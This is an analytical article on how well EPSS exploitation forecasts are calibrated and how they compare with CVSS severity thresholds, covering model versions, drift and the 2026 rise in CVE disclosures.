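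The sensors recorded exploitation of almost 8,000 of the 192,035 published CVEs in December 2022, a base rate of about 4.2%. A constant forecast at that rate scores 0.042 × 0.958, or about 0.040. Version 3 scored 0.0162, about 59% lower, and this reduction describes its performance better than the raw score does.

Jacobs and colleagues also describe a Brier score of 0 as perfectly calibrated and 1 as perfectly uncalibrated. This is not quite right, because the constant forecast is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.040. The Brier score combines calibration with the model's ability to separate cases. If we group cases that have the same forecast, it splits up exactly:

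Brier score = b(1 − b) + Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)²

Here group k contains the nₖ of the N cases that have the forecast pₖ, and attackers exploited a share oₖ of them. The added sum is the calibration error. The subtracted sum, called resolution, is larger when the groups' exploitation rates are further from the base rate.

By the same arithmetic, the 2019 model could remove roughly 15% of the constant forecast's error if the forecast for each of its seven bands equaled the band's actual exploitation rate, making the calibration error zero. Nearly two thirds of that reduction comes from the 61 vulnerabilities in the top band. A model with a ROC AUC of 0.838 can therefore reduce error only modestly. The 15% is not directly comparable with version 3's 59%, because the 2019 model forecast exploitation in a new vulnerability's first year, while version 3 forecast exploitation in the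 next month for CVEs of every age.

Version 3's task was easier in one respect, because attackers often return to the same vulnerabilities. By December 2022 the sensors had recorded attempts against about 12,000 CVEs. The Cyentia Institute's figures suggest that 60% to 70% of such CVEs are active in a typical month. A forecaster with access to those records could give each of the 12,000 a probability of about 65%, and every other CVE a probability close to zero. A rough calculation puts the score of these forecasts between 0.015 and 0.019, about the same as version 3's.

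This simple forecast would need the partners' private data, and it could not rank the 180,000 CVEs with no recorded attack. Version 3 did as well without using recent sightings. But the comparison means that the overall Brier score mostly reflects flaws that attackers were already using. It is a weak test of the forecasts for flaws that nobody has yet attacked, for which defenders have no other evidence of exploitation.

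### Correcting the probabilities

If a model ranks vulnerabilities well but its probabilities are the wrong size, the developer can recalibrate them without refitting the whole model. Platt scaling fits a second logistic regression with the original score as its only input. When that score is the log odds z, the corrected log odds are

z′ = c + d × z

The developer estimates c and d from observed outcomes. A positive c raises every forecast, and a d between 0 and 1 makes the forecasts less extreme.

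For the 2019 comparison sample, the simplest correction would set d to 1 and c to 0.34, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. A forecast of 2% would become 2.8%, and one of 50% would become 58%. This would close most of the gap between 197 and 276, but the forecasts from 1.71% to 5.8% would still be too low, because they needed to roughly double.

Isotonic regression can correct errors that vary along the scale. It replaces the scores with the best-fitting set of probabilities that never decreases as the original score rises. Suppose three groups of 100 vulnerabilities, in order of increasing score, have 3, 7 and 5 exploited members. The middle group's rate is higher than the top group's, so the method merges the two and gives both 6%, while the lowest group gets 3%. Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling, especially at the top of the scale, where there are few cases. It also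 gives many vulnerabilities identical scores.

Both methods need outcomes that the developer did not use to fit the original model, and the final test needs outcomes from a still later period. Otherwise the correction will look better than it is. Even a properly tested correction can go out of date. One fitted when the base rate was 3.5% would leave the forecasts too low after the rate rose to 4.2%.

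Empirical Security says it refined the calibration of version 5 to bring scores closer to the observed rates. The performance figures in its announcement measure ranking, so they cannot confirm this. Platt scaling with a positive d does not change the ranking.

### Calibration for one vendor, device type or network

Good calibration across all vulnerabilities can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model has identical inputs for 1,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers have used 100 of them before and will use 65 of those again this month, along with 9 of the other 900. A well-fitted model gives every vulnerability a 7.4% probability, which is right for the whole group but too low for the 100, whose actual rate is 65%, and too high for the 900, whose actual rate is 1%.

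In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST paper, Mell and Spring (2025) argue that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, because the model has no direct input for past exploitation. A past attack is evidence that the flaw is useful, that attackers can reach it and that sensors can detect it. Mell and Spring base their argument on the model's design and FIRST's documentation and do not measure the error, but it is likely because attackers often return to old flaws.

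They go further and treat EPSS scores as lower bounds on the true probability, which is harder to defend. They read each score as a forecast for a vulnerability with no previous attacks. But the training data include vulnerabilities that had already been attacked, so the score is an average over those with and without previous attacks. If the scores are right on average and too low for vulnerabilities with previous attacks, they must be too high for some of the others.

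Forecasts for individual vendors can have the same problem. In the 2019 formula, the average forecast is guaranteed to match the exploited share only for the seven vendors that have a coefficient, and only in the training data. Cisco has no coefficient, so its flaws could be exploited more often than the formula predicts, and those of other unlisted vendors less often, without changing the overall plot.

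There are too few exploited vulnerabilities to test the forecasts for each vendor separately. The full 2019 sample had about seven exploited Apple vulnerabilities, so a test sample a quarter of that size would have about two. A count of two is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so a forecast for Apple could be several times too high or too low without the test detecting it.

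The labels also make it harder to test forecasts for particular types of device. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the network from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. They report that substation equipment has very low EPSS scores and attribute this to criminals' difficulty in making money from attacking it. That may be correct, but the sensors' limited coverage of industrial equipment could also explain the low scores, and a calibration test using the same sensors cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

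An individual organisation can't test EPSS directly against its own records, because EPSS forecasts an attempt anywhere among the sensors. A company with 400 vulnerabilities and an average forecast of 5% should expect attempts against about 20 of them somewhere in the world within 30 days. If its own network records attempts against only two, that does not contradict the forecasts. The company can still check whether its alerts tend to involve the higher-scoring flaws. With enough data, it could also use Platt scaling to estimate local probabilities, but a correction based on only two attacks would be mostly noise.

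## Comparing the forecast with severity thresholds

One fair way to compare two rules is to match their coverage and compare the effort each needs, which suits an organisation that must reach a set level of protection. Another is to match their effort and compare their coverage, which suits a team with a fixed number of staff.

### The 2019 comparison

Jacobs and colleagues compared the regression with severity thresholds at equal coverage. Their comparison sample had 6,550 vulnerabilities, of which 276 were exploited. For each whole-number base score, they counted the exploited vulnerabilities with that score or higher, then found the regression cutoff that caught the same number.

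| CVSS rule | Exploited vulnerabilities caught | Coverage | Selected by CVSS | Efficiency of CVSS | Selected by the regression | Efficiency of the regression | Effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 or more | 69 | 25.0% | 813 | 8.5% | 181 | 38% | 77.7% |
| 7.0 or more | 173 | 62.7% | 2,773 | 6.2% | 1,091 | 16% | 60.7% |
| 4.0 or more | 267 | 96.7% | 6,241 | 4.3% | 4,443 | 6% | 28.8% |

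A defender who fixed every vulnerability rated high or critical would have made 2,773 repairs to fix 173 that were exploited. Using the regression's forecasts, the defender could have fixed the same number of exploited vulnerabilities with 1,091 repairs.

The severity rule's efficiency of 6.2% is only about 1.5 times the 4.2% expected from random choice. A random pick of 2,773 vulnerabilities would include about 117 exploited ones, 56 fewer than the severity rule selected. Severity does help somewhat to predict exploitation, since attackers exploited 6.2% of the vulnerabilities rated 7.0 or above and 2.7% of those rated lower.

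The severity rule's efficiency is low partly because it selects so many vulnerabilities. The sample contains only 276 exploited vulnerabilities, so even a perfect rule that selected 2,773 would have an efficiency of 10%. Comparing the regression's 16% efficiency with the severity rule's 6.2% without mentioning effort would therefore exaggerate the difference in how well they rank vulnerabilities.

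At 4.0, the threshold in the payment-card standard, the severity rule selects 95% of the sample and catches 267 exploited vulnerabilities. A random selection of that size would catch 263 on average, so the rule hardly discriminates. The regression can catch 267 with only 28.8% fewer repairs, because some exploited vulnerabilities had very low forecasts. It has to include everything with a forecast of 0.54% or more, which is two thirds of the sample. It saves slightly more repairs than at 7.0 (1,798 against 1,682), but they are a smaller share because the severity rule's list is much longer at 4.0.

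The 2019 paper has no table comparing the two methods at equal effort, but its published cutoffs allow an estimate. If exploited vulnerabilities are spread evenly between neighbouring cutoffs, the regression's 813 highest-ranked vulnerabilities would include about 143 exploited ones (52% coverage), compared with 69 (25%) for the severity rule at 9.0. Its top 2,773 would include about 237 (86%), compared with 173 (63%) for a severity rule that selects the same number.

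Matching effort also avoids relying on hindsight. Jacobs and colleagues could find the regression's cutoff for matching the 7.0 rule, 3.68%, only by looking at the outcomes. A defender choosing a cutoff in advance would not have known that this one would catch 62.7% of the exploited vulnerabilities, but could have taken the 813 highest forecasts without knowing any outcomes.

The published table of CVSS results has a small inconsistency. It includes a "true positive rate" and a coverage figure for each threshold, and Jacobs and colleagues define both as the exploited vulnerabilities selected divided by all exploited vulnerabilities. The two columns should be identical, but they differ:

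| CVSS rule | "True positive rate" as published | Coverage as published | Coverage from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 or more | 31.5% | 25.0% | 69/276 = 25.0% |
| 7.0 or more | 64.9% | 62.7% | 173/276 = 62.7% |
| 4.0 or more | 96.4% | 96.7% | 267/276 = 96.7% |

The false positive rates don't match the counts either (43.8% instead of 41.4% at 7.0), so both rates may come from a different version of the data. The effort comparison uses the coverage column, which agrees with the counts. The discrepancy would matter most at 9.0. If the severity threshold caught 31.5% there, the regression would need about 330 selections instead of 181 to match it, and the saving would fall from 78% to about 59%.

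### The developers' later tests

In a December 2022 test, Jacobs and colleagues compared version 3 of the forecast with a severity threshold. Fixing every CVE with a base score of 7.0 or more would have covered 82.1% of the exploited vulnerabilities, but it would have meant fixing 58.1% of all published CVEs, about 110,000. Fixing every CVE with a version 3 forecast of 8.8% or more would have covered 82% and meant fixing 7.3% of published CVEs, just under 14,000.

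Each rule selected about 15% of published CVEs, or 28,000, so that the rules' coverage could be compared. The numbers selected are only approximately equal because many vulnerabilities share the same CVSS score.

| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2, 3.7% or more | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3 | 90.4% | 24.1% |

The equal-effort result is probably more relevant to most firms. The median firm fixes about 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, so it could not follow a rule that selects 58% of them. No firm has 110,000 different CVEs to fix, so these percentages apply to a particular firm only if its vulnerabilities resemble those on the published list.

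When EPSS version 4 came out in March 2025, Empirical Security repeated the equal-coverage comparison on about 239,000 CVEs that had a CVSS score. Selecting those with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher meant selecting 50.7% of the CVEs and covered 74.6% of the exploited ones. Selecting by EPSS score gave roughly the same coverage with about 6% of the CVEs, which raised efficiency from about 6% under the CVSS rule to 47%. A companion post, Empirical Security's *EPSS*, plots coverage against effort at every threshold, using scores from 1 February 2025 and outcomes over the following 30 days.

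Empirical Security's *Performance* also reports results for January to May 2026. The forecasts it compares with CVSS come from the company's own commercial model, so they are not evidence about EPSS, but its CVSS figures can extend the series. The table shows the 7.0 rule's results in all four tests. Dividing coverage by effort gives the rule's efficiency as a multiple of the base rate, so random choice would score 1.

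| Test | CVSS effort | CVSS coverage | Coverage divided by effort | EPSS effort at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | 42.3% | 62.7% | 1.5 | 16.7% |
| December 2022 | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 | 7.3% |
| Version 4 announcement, 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 1.5 | about 6% |
| January to May 2026 | 50.5% | 76.8% | 1.5 | – |

The severity rule has continued to perform about one and a half times as well as random choice, even though the mix of vulnerabilities, the forecast window and the sensors changed. The effort saved by EPSS rose from 61% in the 2019 paper to 87% in December 2022, but both the model and the task changed between those tests. The 2019 sample contained only newly published vulnerabilities, while the later tests included old ones that attackers were already using.

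Jacobs and colleagues also ran the original regression in the December 2022 test, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. The regression selected 2.9% of CVEs and covered 31.1% of the exploited vulnerabilities, while CVSS had to select 13.7% to cover 32.3%. The regression therefore needed about a fifth of the effort for nearly the same coverage, much as it had at the 9.0 threshold in 2019. Its advantage was similar after more than three years and with a different forecast window, which suggests that the larger savings came mostly from the newer models.

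Even a simple rule can outperform severity ratings. In the same test, Jacobs and colleagues tried selecting every vulnerability described as allowing code execution. This rule selected 17% of CVEs and covered 48% of the exploited ones, with an efficiency of 11.4%. CVSS covered only 33.5% when selecting 15% of CVEs, while EPSS version 3 did far better than both. A less efficient rule selected vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit without an account on the system. It covered 88.1% of the exploited CVEs but required fixing 70% of all CVEs, with an efficiency of 5.1%.

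### The effect of shared labels

The developers of EPSS ran all of these tests. The outcome data came from the same network of partners that supplied the private training labels, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

This favours the forecasts, because the developers fitted the model to what those sensors can detect, while CVSS does not depend on the sensors. If attackers exploit a severe flaw in a factory controller and no sensor can detect the attack, the test counts fixing the flaw under the severity rule as wasted effort and the model's low forecast as correct.

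In the 2019 sample, with 2,773 repairs each, the regression caught an estimated 64 more exploited vulnerabilities than CVSS. This difference would disappear if the sensors had missed another 64 exploited vulnerabilities, all of them selected by CVSS and none by the regression. That is 23% of the number of exploited vulnerabilities recorded. The sensors miss enough exploitation to make this possible, but the misses would have to be very one-sided.

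Missed attacks are a much less plausible explanation for the December 2022 gap. At 15% effort, version 3 of the model covered 57 percentage points more of the nearly 8,000 exploited vulnerabilities than CVSS did, a lead of about 4,500. Missed attacks could shrink that lead, but they would eliminate it only if they numbered in the thousands and fell almost entirely on vulnerabilities that CVSS selected and the model did not.

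### An earlier study of severity alone

Researchers outside the EPSS project have also found evidence that severity is a poor guide to exploitation. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, used public data on vulnerabilities, exploit code and attacks. They borrowed their case-control method from 1950s research linking smoking to lung cancer.

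A case-control study starts with the outcome and looks back for possible causes. Medical researchers, for example, compare patients who have a disease with similar people who don't, to see whether a suspected cause was more common among the patients. Here, the cases are exploited vulnerabilities, the controls are unexploited ones, and the suspected risk factor is a high CVSS score.

In the 2019 counts, 62.7% of the exploited vulnerabilities had a score of 7.0 or more, compared with 41.4% of the unexploited ones. The odds of a high score were therefore 2.4 times as high among the exploited vulnerabilities. But if severe flaws are more common in popular products, and attackers prefer those products anyway, some of the association comes from popularity. Comparing exploited vulnerabilities with similar unexploited ones, which this calculation does not do, would reduce that problem.

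In their 2013 preprint, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, Allodi and Massacci also estimated how much a defender reduces risk by acting on the score. They compare this to estimating how many deaths seat belts prevent. The result depended on what other information the defender had. Among vulnerabilities in exploit kits sold on black markets, fixing those with high or medium scores was associated with a 61% reduction in risk relative to the next level down. In another comparison, a high score meant only a 10% greater chance of exploitation than a low one. They conclude that a policy using the CVSS score alone may be inadequate, and that the score is more informative when combined with other evidence.

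Jacobs and colleagues cite the 2014 study among several in which CVSS did poorly at separating exploited vulnerabilities from the rest. The study supports their finding about severity without relying on their labels or model. But it came out five years before EPSS, so it cannot confirm how much better the EPSS forecasts are.

### The defence of CVSS

FIRST's defence is that the base score was never meant to be used alone for the purpose these tests measure. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as a starting point. The vendor rates a reasonable worst case on an unprotected system, because it doesn't know whether a customer keeps the device in a high-security government room or uses it to provide public Wi-Fi at a music festival. Each customer is then supposed to fill in the threat metric and the environmental metrics,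 which record how the customer has deployed and protected the system.

If users leave the threat metric blank, the calculation assumes a working exploit. This overstates the threat for most vulnerabilities because, according to FIRST, only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. FIRST points users to free sources for filling in the metric, including KEV, Metasploit and a tool for searching Exploit DB, and notes that simple scripts can query them.

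Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, accepts part of this defence, acknowledging that the CVSS documentation clearly says the standard measures technical severity rather than exploitation. The company tested the published base scores because those are the scores people can get. The payment-card standard and CISA's former deadlines also relied on base scores, without requiring threat data from each organisation. CVSS therefore shouldn't be faulted for failing to predict exploitation, but the tests are still a fair assessment of rules that use the base score alone.

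It is less certain how well CVSS would do if defenders used it as FIRST recommends, because none of the developers' tests includes scores with the threat and environmental metrics filled in. FIRST reports "significant efficiency gains" from using environmental metrics in practice but gives no measurements.

Its worked example suggests that adjusted scores may not shorten the list much if the threshold stays at 7.0. The example is a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device:

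| Circumstances, added one after another | Score |
|---|---|
| Base score | 9.3 |
| A firewall protects the device | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system also blocks the known attack | 7.7 |
| The device is also available only some of the time | 7.7 |

After all three adjustments, a rule to fix everything at 7.0 or above would still select the flaw. The lower score could move it down the queue, which helps a team that fixes flaws in order of score.

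The threat metric should help more with finding exploited vulnerabilities, since it uses evidence about attackers. Jacobs and colleagues tested a rule in December 2022 that selected only flaws with a Metasploit module. This gives a rough idea of what the metric could add, since a ready-made exploit in a toolkit is enough for the value "Attacked". The rule's efficiency was 60.5%, about ten times that of the CVSS rule with a threshold of 9.1, but its coverage was only 14.9% because most of the vulnerabilities exploited that month had no Metasploit module. The metric would also count reported attacks and other toolkits, so its coverage would be somewhat higher, but it still mainly identifies flaws with visible evidence of a threat.

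Filling in the metric also does not make the score a forecast. In their 2019 paper, Jacobs and colleagues objected that the earlier version of these metrics, called temporal metrics, was not based on data about how often attacks follow. A user could record that exploit code exists, but the resulting change in the score did not estimate how much more likely an attack had become.

The environmental metrics reflect how important the vulnerable machine is to an organisation, whereas EPSS gives every organisation the same forecast, whether the machine runs a payment system or a lobby display. FIRST's *What is EPSS?*, the user guide to the forecasts, describes CVSS as useful for capturing a vulnerability's fundamental properties and recommends combining it with threat information such as EPSS. The guide notes some correlation between the two scores, but adds that attackers do not target only the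 flaws that do the most damage or are easiest to exploit.

The comparisons also count every exploited vulnerability equally, regardless of severity. In 2019, the CVSS 7.0 rule caught 173 exploited vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical by definition, and missed 103 with lower ratings. The regression also caught 173, but from the whole range of severity. Depending on how much the two sets overlap, between 70 and 173 of the regression's catches could have been high or critical. The number would be about 108 if it caught severe and less severe vulnerabilities at the same rate. To the extent that the ratings reflect real damage, equal coverage did not mean equal protection, and the 60.7% saving in effort overstates the regression's benefit to a defender who cared mainly about severe attacks.

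## Replacing and retraining the model

The 2019 regression predicted exploitation better than severity ratings did, but it was awkward to use because each organisation had to collect the sixteen inputs itself and keep checking for new exploit code and references. According to Empirical Security, the FIRST working group began publishing daily scores from the regression in January 2021, so most users no longer needed to run the formula themselves.

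For version 2, Jacobs and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the model fit in a spreadsheet. They collected the data and calculated the scores centrally, which let them use more than a thousand features and a model that was not a simple sum.

### An interaction that an additive model misses

The 2019 formula adds 1.50 to the log odds for proof-of-concept code, regardless of whether anyone on the internet can reach the flaw or an attacker needs an account on the machine. If the code matters much more for flaws reachable from the internet, the two features interact, and the regression cannot represent this.

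In this invented example, exploit code makes a difference only for remote flaws:

| Group | Vulnerabilities | Exploited | Actual rate | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no exploit code | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Local, exploit code | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 3.7% |
| Remote, no exploit code | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Remote, exploit code | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 17.3% |

The last column shows the maximum likelihood fit. The regression has only an intercept and two coefficients, so it cannot match all four rates. Its forecast is too low for remote flaws with code and too high for flaws that are only remote or only have code. A defender who fixed every flaw with a forecast above 3% would make 2,000 repairs, half of them to local flaws no riskier than those left unfixed.

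An analyst who suspected this interaction could add a feature that equals 1 only for remote flaws with code, and the regression would then fit all four groups. But the 1,477 features of version 3 form more than a million pairs, and an interaction can involve three or more features.

### How boosted trees work

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. In the example, the first question could be whether a flaw is remote, and the second, for remote flaws only, whether it has exploit code. Each end point, or leaf, holds a number to add to the log odds. Because the second question applies only to remote flaws, the tree captures the interaction without anyone specifying it.

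Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors that the earlier trees left:

zₘ = zₘ₋₁ + η fₘ(x)

Here zₘ is the log odds after m trees, fₘ(x) is the number in the leaf that vulnerability x reaches in tree m, and η is the learning rate, a fraction that keeps each step small.

In the example, the forecast for every vulnerability starts at the overall rate of 2.9%, or log odds of −3.51. The average error is 0.200 − 0.029 = 0.171 for remote flaws with code and 0.010 − 0.029 = −0.019 for all others. Dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.0282, converts these errors into steps of 6.07 and −0.67 in log odds. With version 3's learning rate of 0.11, the first tree adds 0.67 and −0.07 to the log odds, which moves the forecasts to 5.5% and 2.7%. The second tree fits the remaining errors, and over many trees the forecasts approach 20% and 1%. This calculation leaves out the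 settings that limit step size and tree complexity.

Versions 2 and 3 use XGBoost, a popular implementation of this method. Version 3 has 65 trees, each with up to 20 tests in a row. The software fits each tree to a random 75% of the training cases, which makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns.

### Five versions

| Version | Scores published from | Features | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
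| 1 | January 2021 | 16 | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 | Boosted trees, 30-day window |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 | More label sources, new features, systematic tuning |
| 4 | March 2025 | – | Malware and endpoint labels, more web sources |
| 5 | 15 June 2026 | – | Better optimisation, calibration and exploit-code data |

Version 3 has 1,096 features for vendors, 188 for types of weakness and 147 for phrases in the vulnerability descriptions. The remaining 46 include the individual CVSS metrics, counts of references and Twitter mentions, and the presence of exploit code in three archives. They also include the number of days since publication, which the 2019 formula did not include.

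Jacobs and colleagues started with 28,724 candidates and again removed the rare ones, but they kept vendors with as few as ten CVEs, whereas the 2019 rule had required about 250.

For version 4, Empirical Security added mentions from hundreds of websites, flaws that the internet-scanning service Shodan looks for, and reports from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. It also reduced the weakness types to 22 categories and removed several sources that had stopped updating. For version 5, it improved the classifier that finds and categorises published exploit code.

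### Comparing the versions

Jacobs and colleagues ran the first three versions and the CVSS base score on the same December 2022 test. They also trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on the version 3 data. The last column gives the cutoff with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of efficiency and coverage.

| Method | PR AUC | Cutoff with the highest F1 |
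|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 0.051 | 9.7 |
| EPSS version 1 | 0.300 | 20% |
| EPSS version 2 | 0.429 | 16% |
| Transformer | 0.737 | – |
| EPSS version 3 | 0.780 | 36% |

Random scores would get about 0.042, the base rate, so CVSS was barely better than chance on this measure.

The result for version 1 understates what a logistic regression can do. Jacobs and colleagues had fitted that version on data from 2016 to 2018 to predict attacks in a flaw's first twelve months, but the test covered one month in 2022 and flaws of every age. They do not report a regression refitted to the newer data. The gain from 0.300 to 0.780 therefore combines the switch to trees with changes in the features, labels and forecast window, and these figures don't show how much the trees contributed.

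The other rows suggest that the data and tuning mattered a great deal. Versions 2 and 3 both use XGBoost but differ by 0.351, while XGBoost and the transformer differ by only 0.042 on identical data. Some of version 3's lead over version 2 may also come from its training labels, which matched the test's mix of sensors more closely than version 2's did.

Version 5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, and version 4 scored 0.514, an improvement of 23% according to Empirical Security. Version 3's higher score of 0.780 does not show that it was better than version 5, because by 2026 the labels included malware and endpoint detections, the list of CVEs was two thirds longer, and a random guess scored about 0.025.

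Dividing each version's score by the score of random guessing does not make different tests comparable. Version 3 scored about 19 times as high as chance in 2022, and version 5 about 25 times as high in 2026. That reverses the order of their raw scores, but attacks that endpoint software detects may still be harder to predict than attacks that network sensors detect. Two versions can be ranked only by testing them on the same vulnerabilities, dates and labels.

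Version 4 was nearly fourteen months old on the test date, so part of the performance gap between versions 4 and 5 may come from version 4's older training data rather than better modelling in version 5.

### What users lost

Nobody can calculate a version 3 score by hand, and outsiders cannot calculate one by computer because the data, model and code are private, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes.

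Users also lost the simple explanation of a score, because in a boosted model a feature's effect depends on the others. Jacobs and colleagues use SHAP values, which split a forecast into the average forecast plus one contribution per feature. The method calculates a feature's contribution by adding the features in every possible order and averaging how much the forecast changes when that feature is added.

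Suppose a boosted model has learned the four rates in the invented example exactly. Its average forecast is 2.9%. For a local flaw with exploit code, learning about the code first raises the forecast to 10.5%, because half of all flaws with code are remote. Learning about the code after learning that the flaw is local changes nothing. Averaging the two changes gives exploit code a contribution of +3.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives "local" −5.7, which brings the total to 1%. The sum is correct, but an analyst would be wrong to read the +3.8 as the effect of exploit code on this flaw, because local flaws without code have the same 1% forecast.

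SHAP values averaged over many vulnerabilities still show which inputs the model relies on. The most influential feature in version 3 was the number of references, followed by "remote attackers", "code execution" and exploit code in Exploit DB. All four have close counterparts among the sixteen features of the 2019 model.

The third loss was the ability to score a flaw without a published CVE record. This affects publicly known flaws as well as secret ones. As of 5 October 2026, according to Empirical Security's *Research* page, public advisories contained at least 1,983 CVE identifiers that had no record in the CVE list. Some of these flaws already had exploit code. The 2019 formula could have scored them from the advisories alone.

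### Where a simple regression still serves

A regression remains useful as a baseline. If a more complex model predicts only slightly better than a regression fitted to the same features and labels, the improvement may not justify the loss of transparency.

It is also a reasonable choice for a local model, which estimates what will happen on one organisation's network. In *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, Empirical Security explains that EPSS has no information about which machines an organisation runs, which ones attackers can reach or what protects them. This gap is real, although the company sells local models and so has an interest in stressing it.

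A small local regression could use the EPSS forecast as one of its inputs:

z = a + b × ln(EPSS/(1 − EPSS)) + c × exposed

The variable "exposed" equals 1 if the machine is reachable from the internet. With invented values of a = −1.5, b = 0.8 and c = 1.2, a flaw with an EPSS score of 5% has a local probability of 6.6% on an exposed machine and 2.1% on an internal one. Security staff can see that the difference comes from the exposure term, c.

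With only a handful of recorded attacks, even these three coefficients would be unreliable, but 65 deep trees would be far worse.

### Drift

The developers refresh the inputs every day, so a score can change while the model stays the same. Retraining changes the model itself. It is needed because of drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in the training data.

Jay Jacobs, who leads the work on EPSS, wrote in the version 4 announcement for Empirical Security that version 3's accuracy had "slowly and just slightly degraded" over two years, though it still easily beat version 2. He gave no figures. An earlier experiment also suggests that drift was slow at the time. While tuning version 3, Jacobs and colleagues tried training on six months, one year, two years and three years of data, and one year worked only slightly better than the others. If attackers' habits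 had been changing quickly, the oldest data should have hurt performance more.

Drift can begin when an organization starts filing many more CVEs. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set of monthly counts, notes that the Linux project gained the right to assign its own identifiers in February 2024 and then issued them for thousands of bug fixes. A model trained on earlier data would have learned the exploitation rate of a much smaller, more selective group of Linux flaws. Microsoft's numbers have changed even more abruptly. Empirical Security reports that the company published 1,408 CVEs on a single monthly patch day in 2026, compared with 1,244 in all of 2025.

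Suppose a vendor used to publish 1,000 flaws a year, of which attackers exploited 50. It now publishes 4,000, of which they exploit 80. A model fitted to the old data gives the vendor's typical flaw a 5% chance of being exploited, so it predicts 200 exploited flaws, 2.5 times the actual number. Lowering the model's intercept would correct the forecasts if every vendor's numbers had changed in the same way. If only some vendors' numbers changed, the model also ranks flaws in the wrong order, and the developers have to refit it.

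### When the version changes, so do the scores

Retraining also changes the scores suddenly. When Empirical Security compared versions 3 and 4, the same probability cutoff selected different shares of all CVEs, except at about 2.5%, where the shares were equal. This change was unintended, and it probably happened because version 4 counted thousands of flaws used by malware that version 3 had not.

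The switch to version 5 on 15 June 2026 is visible in the score histories of individual flaws. Scores rose sharply that day on cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* and *CVE-2026-5613* pages, and fell on its *CVE-2026-10180* and *CVE-2026-9513* pages.

| Vulnerability | Before | From 15 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5213 | 0.04% | 0.71% | about 18 times as high |
| CVE-2026-5613 | 0.09% | 0.69% | about 8 times as high |
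| CVE-2026-10180 | 1.43% | 1.05% | 27% lower |
| CVE-2026-9513 | 4.84% | 1.06% | 78% lower |

The highest of these scores was more than 100 times the lowest under version 4, and is about one and a half times the lowest under version 5. Four flaws are too few to show whether scores in general moved closer together, but they do show that a new version of the model can change which flaws exceed a fixed cutoff. When the version changed, an organisation that fixed everything above 0.5% would have had two more flaws to fix, and one with a cutoff of 4% would have had one fewer, presumably without any new information about the flaws.

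People can keep using a published cutoff after the model version it came from has been replaced. In 2026, when version 4 had already replaced version 3, VentureBeat advised readers to deal within 24 hours with any flaw scoring 0.088 or more. Version 3 matched the coverage of the CVSS 7.0 rule at that cutoff in December 2022. There is no reason to expect the same cutoff to select the same share of flaws, or catch the same share of attacks, under a later version.

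Version changes can also mislead people who watch for changes in the scores. In runZero's *Not just the score*, the security company's Tod Beardsley suggests that a sudden spike may be the first sign of trouble. That is sensible advice within one version, but on 15 June the version change would have raised an alarm about CVE-2026-5213. Trend figures can also jump when the model changes. For example, Salivio reports that FIRST tracks the number of immediately risky vulnerabilities partly by counting those with an EPSS score above 10%.

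An organisation can avoid the jumps by staying on an old version. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* describes a paid service that supplies versions 3 and 4 alongside version 5. This gives the organisation time to compare the versions and reset its cutoffs, but the longer it waits, the more the old version will have drifted.

### More vulnerabilities, with less information about each

The CVE list grew faster in 2026 than in any of the years whose data was used to build the earlier models. Epoch AI counted 17,004 new CVEs in October 2026, four times as many as in October 2025 (4,235). From July to October 2026, 53,937 new CVEs were added, more than in all of 2025. By 21 November, nearly a fifth of all published CVEs had been published after version 5.

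AI-assisted searching is a major cause of the growth. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities on its own. In June, major software makers and projects published about 1,500 high and critical CVEs, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Some of the growth has other causes. Salivio reports that FIRST also pointed to a steep rise in the number of identifiers that the security firm VulnCheck was assigning to flaws that had lacked one.

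The model's accuracy depends partly on whether attackers exploit AI-found flaws as often as others. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, roughly the same as the overall rate. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, and attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

Sources disagree on whether exploitation is growing as fast as disclosure. Empirical Security reports that exploited vulnerabilities have not kept pace with disclosures, but *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google finding that exploitation grew by almost 100%. If Google compared the first eight months of each year, exploitation grew at least as fast as publication, which rose 85% over the same months according to Epoch AI's figures.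 The developers cannot assume that the base rate of exploitation will fall just because more vulnerabilities are published.

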